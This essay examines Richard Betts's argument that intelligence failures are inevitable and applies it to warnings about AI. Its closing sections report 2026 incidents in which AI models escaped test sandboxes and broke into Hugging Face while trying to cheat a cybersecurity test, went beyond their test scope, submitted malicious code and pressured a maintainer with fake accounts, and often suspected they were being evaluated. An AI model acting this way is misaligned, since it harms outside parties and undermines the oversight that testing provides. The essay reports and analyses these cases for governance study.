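# Richard Betts on why intelligence failures are inevitable, and what it means for AI governance

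## What did Betts argue in 1978?

An intelligence failure occurs when a government misjudges a threat, or judges it correctly but fails to act, and suffers harm as a result. The best-known American case is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. After such a disaster, governments tend to look for the fault in their intelligence agencies and reorganise them. Richard K. Betts, an American political scientist, argued that no reorganisation can end these failures in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), an article in the journal *World Politics*. He reasoned that the evidence of a coming attack is usually ambiguous, most remedies introduce errors of their own, and leaders often dismiss correct warnings. Dujmovic (2007) called the article a classic in a review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*. Governments that hope to spot a dangerous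 AI system in time to restrain it depend on warning in much the same way.

In intelligence agencies, collectors gather raw information, such as intercepted messages, satellite photographs and reports from agents. Analysts weigh it and write assessments, which people in the trade call finished intelligence. Scholars call the presidents, ministers, commanders and staffs who read these assessments consumers. In the United States of 1978, the agencies included the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency, which intercepts signals, the intelligence branches of the armed services, and smaller units in the State Department and elsewhere. The Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and was responsible for coordinating the rest.

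Consumers of intelligence most want strategic warning, which is notice of a major threat early enough for leaders to prepare. An agency can fail to warn of a real threat (a miss) or warn of a threat that does not materialise (a false alarm). Which error it makes more often depends partly on its warning threshold, the amount of evidence it requires before it issues a warning. Lowering the threshold brings fewer misses and more false alarms. Betts repeats a story about an official who served in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 and told the worriers every year that there would be no war. He was wrong only twice, which shows that a forecaster who never warns can have an excellent record and still be useless.

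Even counting the errors is hard. Betts takes an example from Avi Shlaim, who had studied the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost the element of surprise, the prediction turns out false and the analysts lose credit for a warning that worked.

### The setting

The article came at the end of a bad decade for American intelligence. The agencies had quarrelled for years over how the Vietnam War was going. On Yom Kippur in October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and surprised both Israeli and American intelligence. In 1975 and 1976, the Senate's Church Committee and a House select committee investigated the US agencies. *The Village Voice*, a New York newspaper, published the House committee's draft report.

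Betts knew some of this first-hand. His curriculum vitae (Betts 2020) lists a Harvard doctorate in 1975, a year on the Church Committee's staff and a period in 1977 with the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. He had also helped write the volume of the Church Committee's final report that he cites most often. When the article came out, he held a research post at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, reprinted the article a year later.

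### Why leaders err more often than analysts

Betts begins by arguing that in the best-known intelligence failures, the collectors of raw information seldom made the crucial mistakes, professional analysts sometimes did, and the decision makers who read the analysts' work made them most often. This happens, he writes, because "policy premises constrict perception, and administrative workloads constrain reflection". A leader who has committed a government to a policy reads new reports through the assumptions behind it, and has little time to question those assumptions.

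The shortage of time is easy to underestimate. Betts admits that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, a job he held only briefly, he could not read all the analyses relevant to his work, and a president has far less time. In *Crisis and Intelligence*, an article that grew out of a 1984 conference talk, Allen Kitchens used Betts' account to examine the Tet offensive of 1968, when communist forces surprised the United States and its allies in South Vietnam. North Korea had seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, a week before the offensive, and most of Washington's foreign policy and defence establishment was busy with that.

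Kitchens' other case, the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979, came just after Betts's article and closely fits the point about premises. American policy rested on the assumption that the Shah would survive, so policymakers did not ask whether he would, and analysts had little reason to raise the question. The agencies spent 1978 disagreeing over a formal estimate on Iran and never finished one. Responsibility is hard to divide between policymakers and analysts, because the analysts also had gaps in their information. The US embassy had no direct contact with religious leaders until March 1978. Betts would not have wanted to divide responsibility. He holds that analysis and decision constantly shape each other, so one cannot separate an intelligence failure from a policy failure.

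Betts's ranking of the culprits needs some care, because it rests on famous disasters. Investigators of a disaster can nearly always find a correct warning that somebody ignored, but they do not look for the many times a leader dismissed a warning that was wrong. Betts knew of a related bias. D. Morgan Trujillo, in a 2012 student essay for E-IR, a website on international relations, reports Betts's view that people see the single failure and lose sight of the daily successes. Betts found some reassurance in that.

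### Three places where it goes wrong

Betts looks at three settings in which the link between analysis and decision breaks. In attack warning, analysts must work out in time what an enemy intends. Evidence of the Pearl Harbor attack existed, but it did not travel up the chain of command fast enough. Warnings that do reach leaders tend to contradict the prevailing estimate, so leaders discount them.

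Evaluating operations means judging, during a war, whether one's own side is winning. Betts drew mostly on Vietnam. Agencies that were fighting the war, especially the military ones, read the evidence more hopefully than agencies that were not, such as the CIA, although he notes exceptions. Agencies disagreed widely about enemy numbers before the Tet offensive. According to Kitchens, analysts at the CIA, the DIA and the State Department put communist strength at about 600,000, counting militia, while the US embassy and the military command in Saigon held to 300,000. The higher figure suggested that the war of attrition was not working. The dispute was still unresolved when nearly 70,000 communist soldiers attacked more than a hundred cities and towns at the end of January 1968.

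A leader who receives conflicting assessments can choose the one that suits their policy. The CIA itself was divided. Its analysts had criticised the results of American bombing from 1964 on, but the agency occasionally produced a more optimistic assessment. Betts found one such memorandum, dated June 28, 1965, among President Johnson's papers. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had pointed it out to the president directly.

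Defence planners estimate what forces an adversary might have years from now and how it might use them. These estimates are vague, but budgets depend on them. A military service that wants a new weapon has reason to favour the estimate that justifies it, which makes it difficult to separate intelligence from policy.

### Three barriers to accuracy

Behind these breakdowns Betts sees obstacles that no organisation chart removes. He names "ambiguity of evidence, ambivalence of judgment, and atrophy of institutional reforms".

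Ambiguity can come from too little information or from too much. Before the Tet Offensive, there were so many fragmentary and conflicting reports that the warnings among them had less effect. When evidence points several ways, analysts are tempted to oversimplify it, and their readers rely on instinct.

Betts compares two cases that suggest a general rule about which evidence to trust is unlikely to work. In 1974 American officials failed to foresee the crisis over Cyprus, which ended in a Turkish invasion. The Church Committee partly blamed decision makers' habit of reading the latest raw reports instead of considered analysis. Before the Yom Kippur War in October 1973, officials had made mostly the opposite mistake, disregarding raw indicators of an attack because finished intelligence had played down the chance of war. The obvious lesson from that war was to have leaders read the raw reports,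 but this would have encouraged the habit that contributed to the failure over Cyprus nine months later.

Analysts naturally hedge when the evidence is unclear. But a reader learns nothing new from a sufficiently hedged assessment, and can pick out the half that supports what he already meant to do. Kitchens adds that this can be worse in estimates written jointly by several agencies, because the drafters settle their differences with vague wording. Hedging may still be honest when the evidence really is balanced, because a firm judgment would then mislead.

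The last barrier is the decay of reforms. New procedures take money and effort, and they lapse unless busy consumers get some practical benefit from them. Betts quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who wrote in 1967 that in nearly every organisation not devoted to scholarship "time subverts intelligence". Wilensky argued that this happens because an institution's ordinary aims, such as keeping up authority and smoothing over departmental rivalries, win out in the end.

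### The remedies and what they cost

The most practical part of the article assesses six common proposals for reducing intelligence failures. Betts thinks each is either impractical, because leaders lack the time for it, or has drawbacks as well as benefits.

Analysts could use worst-case analysis, assuming the worst whenever the evidence is unclear, which in effect lowers the threshold for a warning. But responding to every possible threat is expensive, and it wears out the people who have to respond, making them less sensitive to real threats. Betts' best example is from Israel, where the command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. No attack came in May. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had wrongly thought one was likely, and he complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October, when he was right,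 he could not persuade his colleagues. Betts got this account from a personal communication by Michael Handel, a scholar of the war, so it is second-hand. It is still plausible that the false alarm hurt Elazar's reputation and so made the failure in October more likely.

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", in which a leader hears a managed debate among advocates of different policies. He stipulated that the advocates must be roughly equal in power, competence, information and bargaining skill, among other things. Betts replies that nobody can equalise most of these by design. Even if somebody did, the arrangement would strengthen bad arguments along with good ones, and a leader who is not an expert would still have to judge between experts. A wider range of opinion also makes it easier for leaders to find support for a policy they already favour.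 An argument can also be heard without having any effect. Betts cites the memorandum against escalation in Vietnam that George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote in October 1964, which *The Atlantic Monthly* later printed as "The Prophecy the President Rejected".

**Devil's advocacy** means assigning someone to attack the prevailing view, whether or not he believes the attack. Because everyone knows this is his job, listeners can dismiss what he says as a formality, and they may start to dismiss sincere dissenters too. The exercise can also lend respectability to a far-fetched idea. Betts refers here to the "Team B" affair of 1976, in which a panel of outsiders reanalyzed the CIA's evidence on Soviet forces and aims and came to more alarming conclusions. The dispute reached the front page of *The New York Times*.

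**Consolidating the agencies.** Some reformers want to merge agencies or put them under a stronger centre, to reduce duplication and help information flow. Betts objects that rivalry between agencies tends to come back, and that a merger may lose the distinct point of view that comes with each agency's bias. Reformers in different countries have also tended to recommend what another country already had. After the 1973 war there were six proposals for reforming Israeli intelligence, and Betts matched each with an American arrangement.

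| Proposal for Israel after 1973 | American counterpart, according to Betts |
|---|---|
| A special intelligence adviser to the prime minister | Director of Central Intelligence |
| A stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry | The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research |
| More autonomy for non-military intelligence | CIA |
| New rules for sending raw intelligence to researchers and ministers | The routing of signals intelligence from the National Security Agency |
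| A restructured military intelligence service | The DIA, which dates from 1961 |
| A central evaluation unit | Office of National Estimates, which coordinated national estimates until 1973 |

American intelligence had failed to foresee the same war, which shows that these institutions are not enough to prevent surprise. They may still be useful, and the comparison is a little uneven because the United States was not the country under attack.

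**Sanctions and incentives for analysts.** Superiors could respond to hedging and error by punishing mistakes and rewarding accuracy. Betts accepts the criticism that promotion standards in the armed forces had penalised intelligence officers, and that able officers avoided the work. The services had corrected this by the early 1970s, though the DIA had not, and he thought the reform had done some good. Punishing wrong forecasts is riskier. An analyst can be wrong for good reasons, as Betts stressed in his later book, and one who expects a penalty has another motive to hedge.

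**Training leaders to notice their own biases.** Betts puts most of the blame on leaders, and this proposal, which he calls cognitive rehabilitation, addresses that cause most directly. Leaders would learn how their assumptions affect their interpretation of what they read, and how each agency's habits affect what it writes. Betts doubts that urging people to judge better can change their daily habits of judgment. He quotes Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who mocked as "feeble" the textbook advice to believe only reliable intelligence. The leaders who most need the training also have the least time for it. As a substitute, Betts preferred a Director of Central Intelligence with an analyst's mind and a politician's skills, who could explain why the agencies disagreed and press an unwelcome view, provided the president was willing to listen.

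### How strong is the claim?

Betts still thinks reforms can help, though only modestly. He writes that "most procedural reforms that address specific pathologies introduce or accent other pathologies". That leaves room for some that do not, and a reform with side effects can still do more good than harm. In a passage that Kitchens quotes, he writes that changes to the analytic system can improve intelligence "marginally, but not radically". Near the end of the article, he grants that marginal reforms may make error less probable, but says the remaining barriers "make some incidence of failure inevitable".

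Betts argues that some failures will occur in the long run however good the agencies become. He does not claim that any particular failure was bound to happen, or that the rate of failure is fixed. He also does not say how much improvement he means by "marginally". A reform that prevented one surprise attack in five might count as marginal by his standards and would be well worth having.

People still hope for a complete cure partly because investigators find missed signals after a failure. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) draws two propositions from Betts' work: that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a significant failure, and that failures are inevitable. If the signals were there, it seems that a better-organized system would have caught them. Betts thought this belief was itself dangerous when it made governments overconfident that their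 reforms had made threats more predictable.

Betts ended the article by recommending "tolerance for disaster". He meant that leaders and the public should expect to be surprised now and then, even by threats that someone had seen coming, not that agencies should stop trying to improve. In 1982 he published a book on how to prepare for such surprises, *Surprise Attack: Lessons for Defense Planning*.

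## Has the claim held up?

Betts's claim that some intelligence failures are inevitable has held up. Several of his examples also suggest that reform merely exchanges missed threats for false alarms, though he wrote only that most reforms bring new problems. That suggestion is wrong as a general rule, because an agency that gets better at telling real threats from harmless signals can reduce both kinds of error at once.

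### Trading errors and reducing them

In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, McClelland (2011) explained the difference with signal detection theory, which grew out of military work on radar. An analyst's warning threshold is like the blip strength at which a radar operator reports an aircraft. The hit rate is the share of real threats that produce a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods that produce one.

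Discrimination is a separate quantity. Suppose that the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve in quiet weeks and another, further to the right, in weeks when an attack is coming. Discrimination is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and warnings are no better than guesses. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged.

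In a hypothetical example, with numbers not taken from any author discussed here, an agency watches a hostile neighbour for 1,000 weeks, and in 10 of those weeks the neighbour is about to attack.

| System | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (d′ = 2.12) | 80% | 10% | 8 | 2 | 99 |
| Higher threshold, same discrimination | 50% | 1.7% | 5 | 5 | 17 |
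| Better discrimination (d′ = 3) | 81% | 1.7% | 8 | 2 | 17 |

Raising the threshold removes 82 false warnings but adds three misses, the kind of trade that worried Betts. Better discrimination removes the same 82 false warnings without adding misses, but two attacks still come without warning, and 17 of the 25 warnings are false. If the agency with the better system insisted on catching 99 percent of attacks, it would have a false alarm in a quarter of quiet weeks, or about 250.

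False warnings outnumber true ones because attacks are rare. McClelland makes the same point with a workplace drug test that catches 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of non-users. If 2 percent of employees use drugs, only about 28 percent of those who test positive are users.

Governments often respond to a failure by moving the threshold. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the USS *Stark*, an American warship that had tracked the plane without treating it as hostile, and killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, another American warship, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland thinks the *Stark* attack probably made commanders readier to fire. He suggests that failing to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001 had a similar effect on the agencies that then wrongly reported weapons of mass destruction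 in Iraq. People do shift their thresholds in laboratory experiments when the consequences of error change, but McClelland admits that his account of these events is speculation.

Accountability can have the same limited effect. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter in the same 2011 volume, Tetlock and Mellers point out that if rewards and penalties don't change analysts' ability, they can change only the mix of errors. For overall performance to improve, analysts need more skill or better information, or dangerous states need to behave less like harmless ones. Tetlock and Mellers also cite Betts's view that the main political task is to lower expectations of intelligence, and reply that nobody knows how close the agencies are to the best performance possible. An agency that wrongly assumed it had reached the limit would stop looking for improvements it could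 still make.

### The orthodox and the revisionists

Scholars of surprise attack had meanwhile been arguing over how much of it anyone could prevent. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor had described true signals of the attack lost among many irrelevant ones, which she called noise. Betts, Michael Handel, James Wirtz and others built on her work and concluded that surprise is a permanent feature of international politics. Ariel Levite challenged them in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), which traced surprise to avoidable failures by intelligence agencies or policymakers. Betts replied in "Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy" (*International Studies Quarterly*, 1989), and Levite answered him in the same volume. Levite called Betts's side the orthodox school, Betts called Levite's side the revisionists, and both names stuck.

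Few revisionists believed that a state could prevent every surprise, so the orthodox charge of utopianism was not quite fair. They thought each surprise had particular causes that a government could correct. In *Spying Blind* (2007), for example, Amy Zegart blamed September 11 largely on the organisation of the CIA and the FBI, which had not adapted to terrorism after the Cold War. Ephraim Kam, on the orthodox side, held in the 1980s that surprise was inevitable, but he still recommended changes, including that agencies lower their warning threshold. A lower threshold does not by itself make agencies better at telling real threats from false alarms.

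Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, challenged Betts more directly by studying successes alongside failures. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned of Japan's plans and the US Navy ambushed the Japanese fleet. Dahl argued that Washington never had adequate warning of Pearl Harbor. It lacked specific, tactical intelligence about the attack, and its leaders responded poorly to the intelligence they had. At Midway, the intelligence was specific and commanders believed it. Dahl found the same two conditions, precise information and a receptive decision maker, in cases where the authorities stopped terrorist plots. If he is right, agencies can prevent more attacks by collecting better information, even if leaders' judgment doesn't improve.

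Pearl Harbor and Midway are hard to compare because the United States was at peace before the first and at war before the second. Azar Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, emphasizes this distinction. Surprise attacks in the middle of a war sometimes fail because the other side is already alert. Gat lists 13 attempts in the 20th century to open a war by surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and reports that all of them succeeded. In most of the land attacks, the defender could see the troops massing but took this for a bluff, an exercise or a defensive measure.

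This is striking evidence for the orthodox side, but it is weaker than it looks because the list leaves out any attack that was postponed or abandoned when the attacker found the defender ready. Gat considers this objection and still finds an unbroken record astonishing, though it may be less so if attackers mostly go ahead when they expect to succeed. The list also doesn't show how often the same agencies correctly warned of other things.

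Avner Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, replied to Gat with cases in which warning had worked. The United States did not foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran, but according to Barnea the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned its government a year ahead, and Israel stockpiled oil. The difference suggests that there is something to learn from the better service. Barnea wants Israel to study American and British reforms, and complains that it never carried out the main changes that official inquiries recommended after 1973 and 2003. Gat answered that no reform in any country had affected the outcome of the attacks on his list. The American record supports him to some extent, since by Barnea's own account the United States has reformed its agencies dozens of times since 1947 and was still surprised in 2001.

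### Betts on September 11 and Iraq

Betts took up the two major American intelligence failures of the early 2000s in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007). According to Dujmovic, the book sorts the causes of failure into three kinds of enemy. Outside enemies are foreign adversaries who conceal their plans. Innocent enemies, which most reformers concentrate on, are organisational faults such as negligence, gaps in coverage and missing skills. Inherent enemies are limits of the human mind and of intelligence work itself, which persist whoever is in charge. Betts observed that "cognition cannot be altered by legislation" and considered inherent enemies "extraordinarily resistant" to reform, though not unbeatable.

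Betts moved closer to the revisionists in his assessment of September 11. In 1978 he had found little fault with those who collected raw information, but he now held that the main failure before the attacks was "insufficient collection of unambiguous information", much as Dahl would later say of Pearl Harbor. He still blamed leaders for most failures, and he warned that all-out collection has drawbacks, including a loss of focus. He proposed that every major estimate include the views of a generalist, someone known for exceptional thinking, who would argue that events might break sharply with the past. He thought less of the reform Congress passed in 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence. To Betts, the new post was basically the old Director of Central Intelligence, and presidents could have given the old directors more authority if they had been willing.

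Betts was more forgiving of the analysts' conclusion about Iraq than of how they presented it. He thought Iraq's past behaviour made it reasonable to suspect hidden weapons, but the analysts should have made plain how little direct evidence they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, show how lopsided the presentation was. The summary of the 2002 estimate opened with 42 paragraphs supporting the view that Iraq was pursuing such weapons, while the main dissent on the nuclear programme filled a two-paragraph text box at the end. Friedman and Zeckhauser think analysts should describe uncertainty, and they attribute this kind of imbalance to a belief that analysts should eliminate it. In a footnote, they find a trace of that belief in Betts, who wrote in 1978 that intelligence should "extract certainty from uncertainty".

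### Can anyone measure judgment and improve it?

For a long time nobody could say how good intelligence forecasts were, because agencies seldom gave numerical probabilities or checked the outcomes. A poor scoring method can also encourage analysts to overstate their confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst who thinks a dictator has a 60 percent chance of surviving the year. If her superiors count only how often she is right, she does best by saying he will survive. The Brier score, a standard measure, rewards her for reporting the probability she believes. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the dictator's chance really is 60 percent, she can expect a score of 0.24 for saying so and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

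Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, measured the accuracy of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit from March 2005 to December 2011. The unit's analysts attached numbers to their judgments, and subject experts determined what had happened. The forecasts were on the correct side of even odds 94 percent of the time. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.074, against 0.24 for someone who always gave the overall frequency of the events. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The analysts erred mostly by being too cautious, and moving their probabilities closer to 0 or 1 cut the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

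Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear. They also left out forecasts that used vague words such as "could". Including each group under cautious assumptions raised the average score only to 0.090 and 0.097, respectively. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, drew on 3,622 forecasts and found no sign that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

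The Canadian results show that analysts can be good at forecasting, but finding out whether people can get better at it requires an experiment. Tetlock and Mellers called for forecasting competitions in their 2011 chapter and later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team that won a tournament sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probabilistic reasoning. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of the first two years, covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Forecasters who had training or worked in teams were more accurate, and those who forecast well tended to keep doing so, which luck would not explain. Pharmacy Times reported in *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*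 that teams did about 10 percent better than individuals.

This is good evidence that discrimination can be improved. It is much less certain that the gains extend to surprise attack.

The first is the rarity of attacks. The variance in the Canadian data implies that the events being forecast occurred either about 40 or about 60 percent of the time, whereas an attack might come in one week out of a hundred. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the unit's overall discrimination is a d′ of about 2.2, close to that of the original system in the table. With that much skill, an agency that caught eight attacks in ten would still issue about eleven false warnings for every true one.

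Past frequencies may also be no guide. Tetlock and Mellers ask what the base rate was in 1991 for the break-up of a multiethnic empire like the Soviet Union, or in 2001 for an unprecedented mass-casualty attack on American soil. They report that both experts and statistical models do poorly at spotting when a stable situation turns unstable. Tournament organisers also supply the questions, whereas a government can be surprised by something it never thought to ask about.

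Intelligence analysts also face opponents who try to mislead them, which is not true of forecasters for most events in a forecasting tournament. Before the 1973 war, Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal until Israel grew used to them, and two days before attacking, Egypt let Israel see reservists going home. An enemy who studies the defender's indicators can make preparations for an attack look routine, which makes real warnings harder to distinguish from false alarms.

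Finally, tournaments test forecasters, and Betts put most of the blame on the people who read the forecasts.

### When the warning is right

A correct warning can be lost at any point between the analyst and the decision. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) therefore objects to calling a whole warning process a success or a failure. She grades the analysis, the communication and the political response separately, on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure.

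| Case, as graded by Ikani | Analysis | Communication | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

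The grades are Ikani's own judgments on three cases she chose as illustrations, so they don't show how common each pattern is. The cases do show why both schools can find support. In 2015 American intelligence knew that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic Party's network. An FBI agent telephoned to warn the party, and the switchboard put him through to a general help desk. The party did not cooperate fully for another nine months, which better procedures could have prevented. The response to warnings before the annexation of Crimea is much closer to what Betts described. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their EU colleagues in person, but the colleagues attributed the warnings to the two men's hostility to Russia.

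Governments were similarly divided over warnings of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. American and British intelligence predicted the invasion months ahead, and the Biden administration believed the prediction. France and Germany did not, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ikani attributes their disbelief partly to the memory of Iraq. If so, the false alarm about Iraqi weapons was still damaging the credibility of American warnings about twenty years later.

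Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that military plans should take effect on ambiguous warning, whereas planners tend to assume that a clear signal will arrive in time for final preparations. She recalls a meeting at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. At Pearl Harbor, the navy had sent out a war warning ten days before the attack, and radar operators detected the incoming planes about an hour before, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers.

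Acting on weaker evidence means acting on more false alarms, and Copple does not estimate how many. The harm from a false alarm depends on the action taken. Gat points out that in 1973 Israeli intelligence wrongly judged that Syria would not attack, but the army still raised its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177 because of intelligence reports of the Syrian build-up. He believes that Israel would otherwise have lost the Heights. Sending a hundred extra tanks was a much smaller step than calling up the reserves, so the army could reasonably do it on a warning that might well have been false.

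AI tools might now improve discrimination, and they directly address one of Betts's causes of failure, since software can read the reports that busy officials cannot. How much surprise they would prevent depends on why warnings fail. If the signals are usually there among the noise, as Wohlstetter thought, a system that reads everything should find more of them. If Dahl is right that the decisive information is often missing, faster reading will help less than a well-placed source. Gat notes that on the night before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Israel had no informer among the thousands of men preparing to carry it out. Deception would also remain a problem. A system trained on Egypt's behaviour before 1973 would have learned to expect autumn troop build-ups at the canal to end without an attack. Officials might also reject a correct warning. According to Copple, Israeli intelligence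 officials had read Hamas's plan for the 2023 attack more than a year earlier and dismissed it as "totally imaginative", and they could have dismissed the same warning from a machine.

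## Do warnings about AI fail in the ways Betts described?

Some warnings about AI do fail in the ways Betts described. In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Months earlier, two employees had warned OpenAI's executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives continued anyway, as leaders often did in Betts's cases. But AI differs from his subject in that private companies hold much of the evidence, there may be no enemy planning an attack, and no past AI catastrophe shows how much evidence should prompt a response.

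### From surprise attack to technological surprise

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) extends the study of surprise from war to technology, including AI. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published it in May. The paper cites Betts's 1980 article "Surprise Despite Warning" among other scholarship on surprise, but does not test whether the barriers he described in 1978 apply to AI. Langan Riekhof and Lin agree with Betts that nobody can eliminate surprise. They also observe that policymakers can escape responsibility for doing nothing by blaming a failure of warning.

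Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly overturns a government's core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The surprise can come from a discovery, its timing, an unplanned use of something familiar, or effects that appear decades later. Unlike a surprise attack, it needs no perpetrator. They admit that the label is partly a matter of choice, because policymakers decide what deserves a major response.

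Their main example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI. Most AI researchers were not shocked, since Chinese publications, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress, but officials seldom talked to the people who followed that work. Observers also failed to imagine that Chinese engineers, cut off from the best chips by American export controls, would tailor their software to get more out of lesser chips.

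Langan Riekhof and Lin do not describe any warning about DeepSeek that officials heard and rejected. They blame poor communication, which governments can improve more easily than leaders' judgment. It is also unclear how much harm the United States suffered, so R1 may have been a surprise without being an intelligence failure.

Langan Riekhof and Lin disagree with Betts about one remedy. They want decision makers to have a permanent devil's advocate, whereas Betts thought that listeners dismiss assigned dissent as a formality. Their reply, in effect, is that the devil's advocate would at least get contingency plans written, which can be useful even if nobody believed the person who asked for them.

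### Ambiguous tests, divided experts, weakened promises

Capability evaluations are the nearest thing AI has to intelligence indicators. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. If it can, its developer or a government has some time to prepare before people misuse the model or it causes harm on its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testing before and after release, in close contact with the country's cyber security and defence science agencies.

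These tests avoid part of the ambiguity that troubled Betts, because they measure what a model can do. In 1973 Israel could count Egyptian troops at the canal but misjudged what Egypt meant to do with them. Developers also need to know how a model will behave when it has the choice, and the evidence on that is much less clear. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a good result harder to trust. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

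Betts mostly used "ambivalence of judgment" to mean hedging, but AI experts are more inclined to disagree outright. In *AI as normal technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic policy interventions. Others think control is already slipping. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, is quoted in Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) asking what to expect of much more powerful models if developers cannot contain OpenAI's current one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the safety of nuclear plant systems, told Booth that sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models, are notoriously insecure. In her view, OpenAI's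 sandbox was never truly sealed because it was connected to a service for downloading software.

Both may be right, but Khlaaf's point is a reason for better isolation, while Hobbhahn's raises doubts about building stronger models at all. An executive who wants to keep building can cite Khlaaf and ignore Hobbhahn, much as President Johnson could choose between assessments of the bombing of Vietnam.

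The evidence for Betts's third barrier, the decay of reforms, is less clear. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Such a promise puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on, which is the sort of ordinary institutional pressure that Wilensky blamed. But Betts was describing procedures that lapse because busy people stop using them, whereas Anthropic deliberately changed its policy.

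Some reforms are weakened before they take effect. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents. According to Booth, that covers only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others changed it. Such a high reporting threshold spares officials false alarms, but it also means they won't hear about most near misses.

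### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI dates the first signs of trouble to May 2026, when AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, unexpectedly began communicating with one another during tests. In early July, agents compromised an internal service and caused an outage. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, which it had reported to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. Booth recounts that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and went looking for material that would raise their scores. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26.

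Other developers, including Anthropic, Meta and Google, disclosed similar incidents. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered outside systems in three incidents. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, which the company's first search had missed. In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

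AISI had an incident of its own. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, as was its standard practice, and the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

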